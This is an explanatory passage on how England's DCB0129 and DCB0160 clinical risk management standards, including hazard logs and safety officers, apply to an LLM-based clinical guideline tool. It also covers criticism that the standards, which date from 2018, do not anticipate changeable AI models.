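England already has standards that cover a guideline tool, whether or not it counts as high-risk under EU rules or as a device under US rules. DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to manage clinical risks proportionately, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer for the whole of development, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0160 requires organisations that use the software, such as hospitals, to assess and manage its risks in their own setting. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the entry for DCB0160, lists urgent and emergency care among the settings the standard covers.

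The central document is a hazard log. In *Clinical Safety*, NHS England asks suppliers to keep one that records how each hazard is detected, evaluated, mitigated and monitored, with timestamps or version control. For a guideline tool, one entry might be "shows an adult dose for a child". The log would list possible causes, such as a passage that has lost its heading, and controls, such as a required age field. The safety officer would then estimate the remaining risk, which requires figures for both p and d. Writing "the clinician will check" without estimating d would leave that risk unknown.

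The standards are less legally binding than their wording suggests. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the standards are legally required, but the NHS England review states that health bodies must currently "have regard to" them, which leaves some room to depart from them. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards and extended it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use those powers.

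The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before hospitals had LLMs. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) criticises them for assuming that software has fixed logic and behaves predictably. An LLM may not behave the same way each time, and a supplier can replace it without changing the screen that users see. The eleven focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 also identified AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after launch. NHS England consulted on revising both standards until 11 September 2026.

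A hospital can act on those criticisms without waiting for new versions. It can treat each change of model, search method or document set as a new release, rerun its fixed questions and have the safety officer update the hazard log before staff see the new answers.
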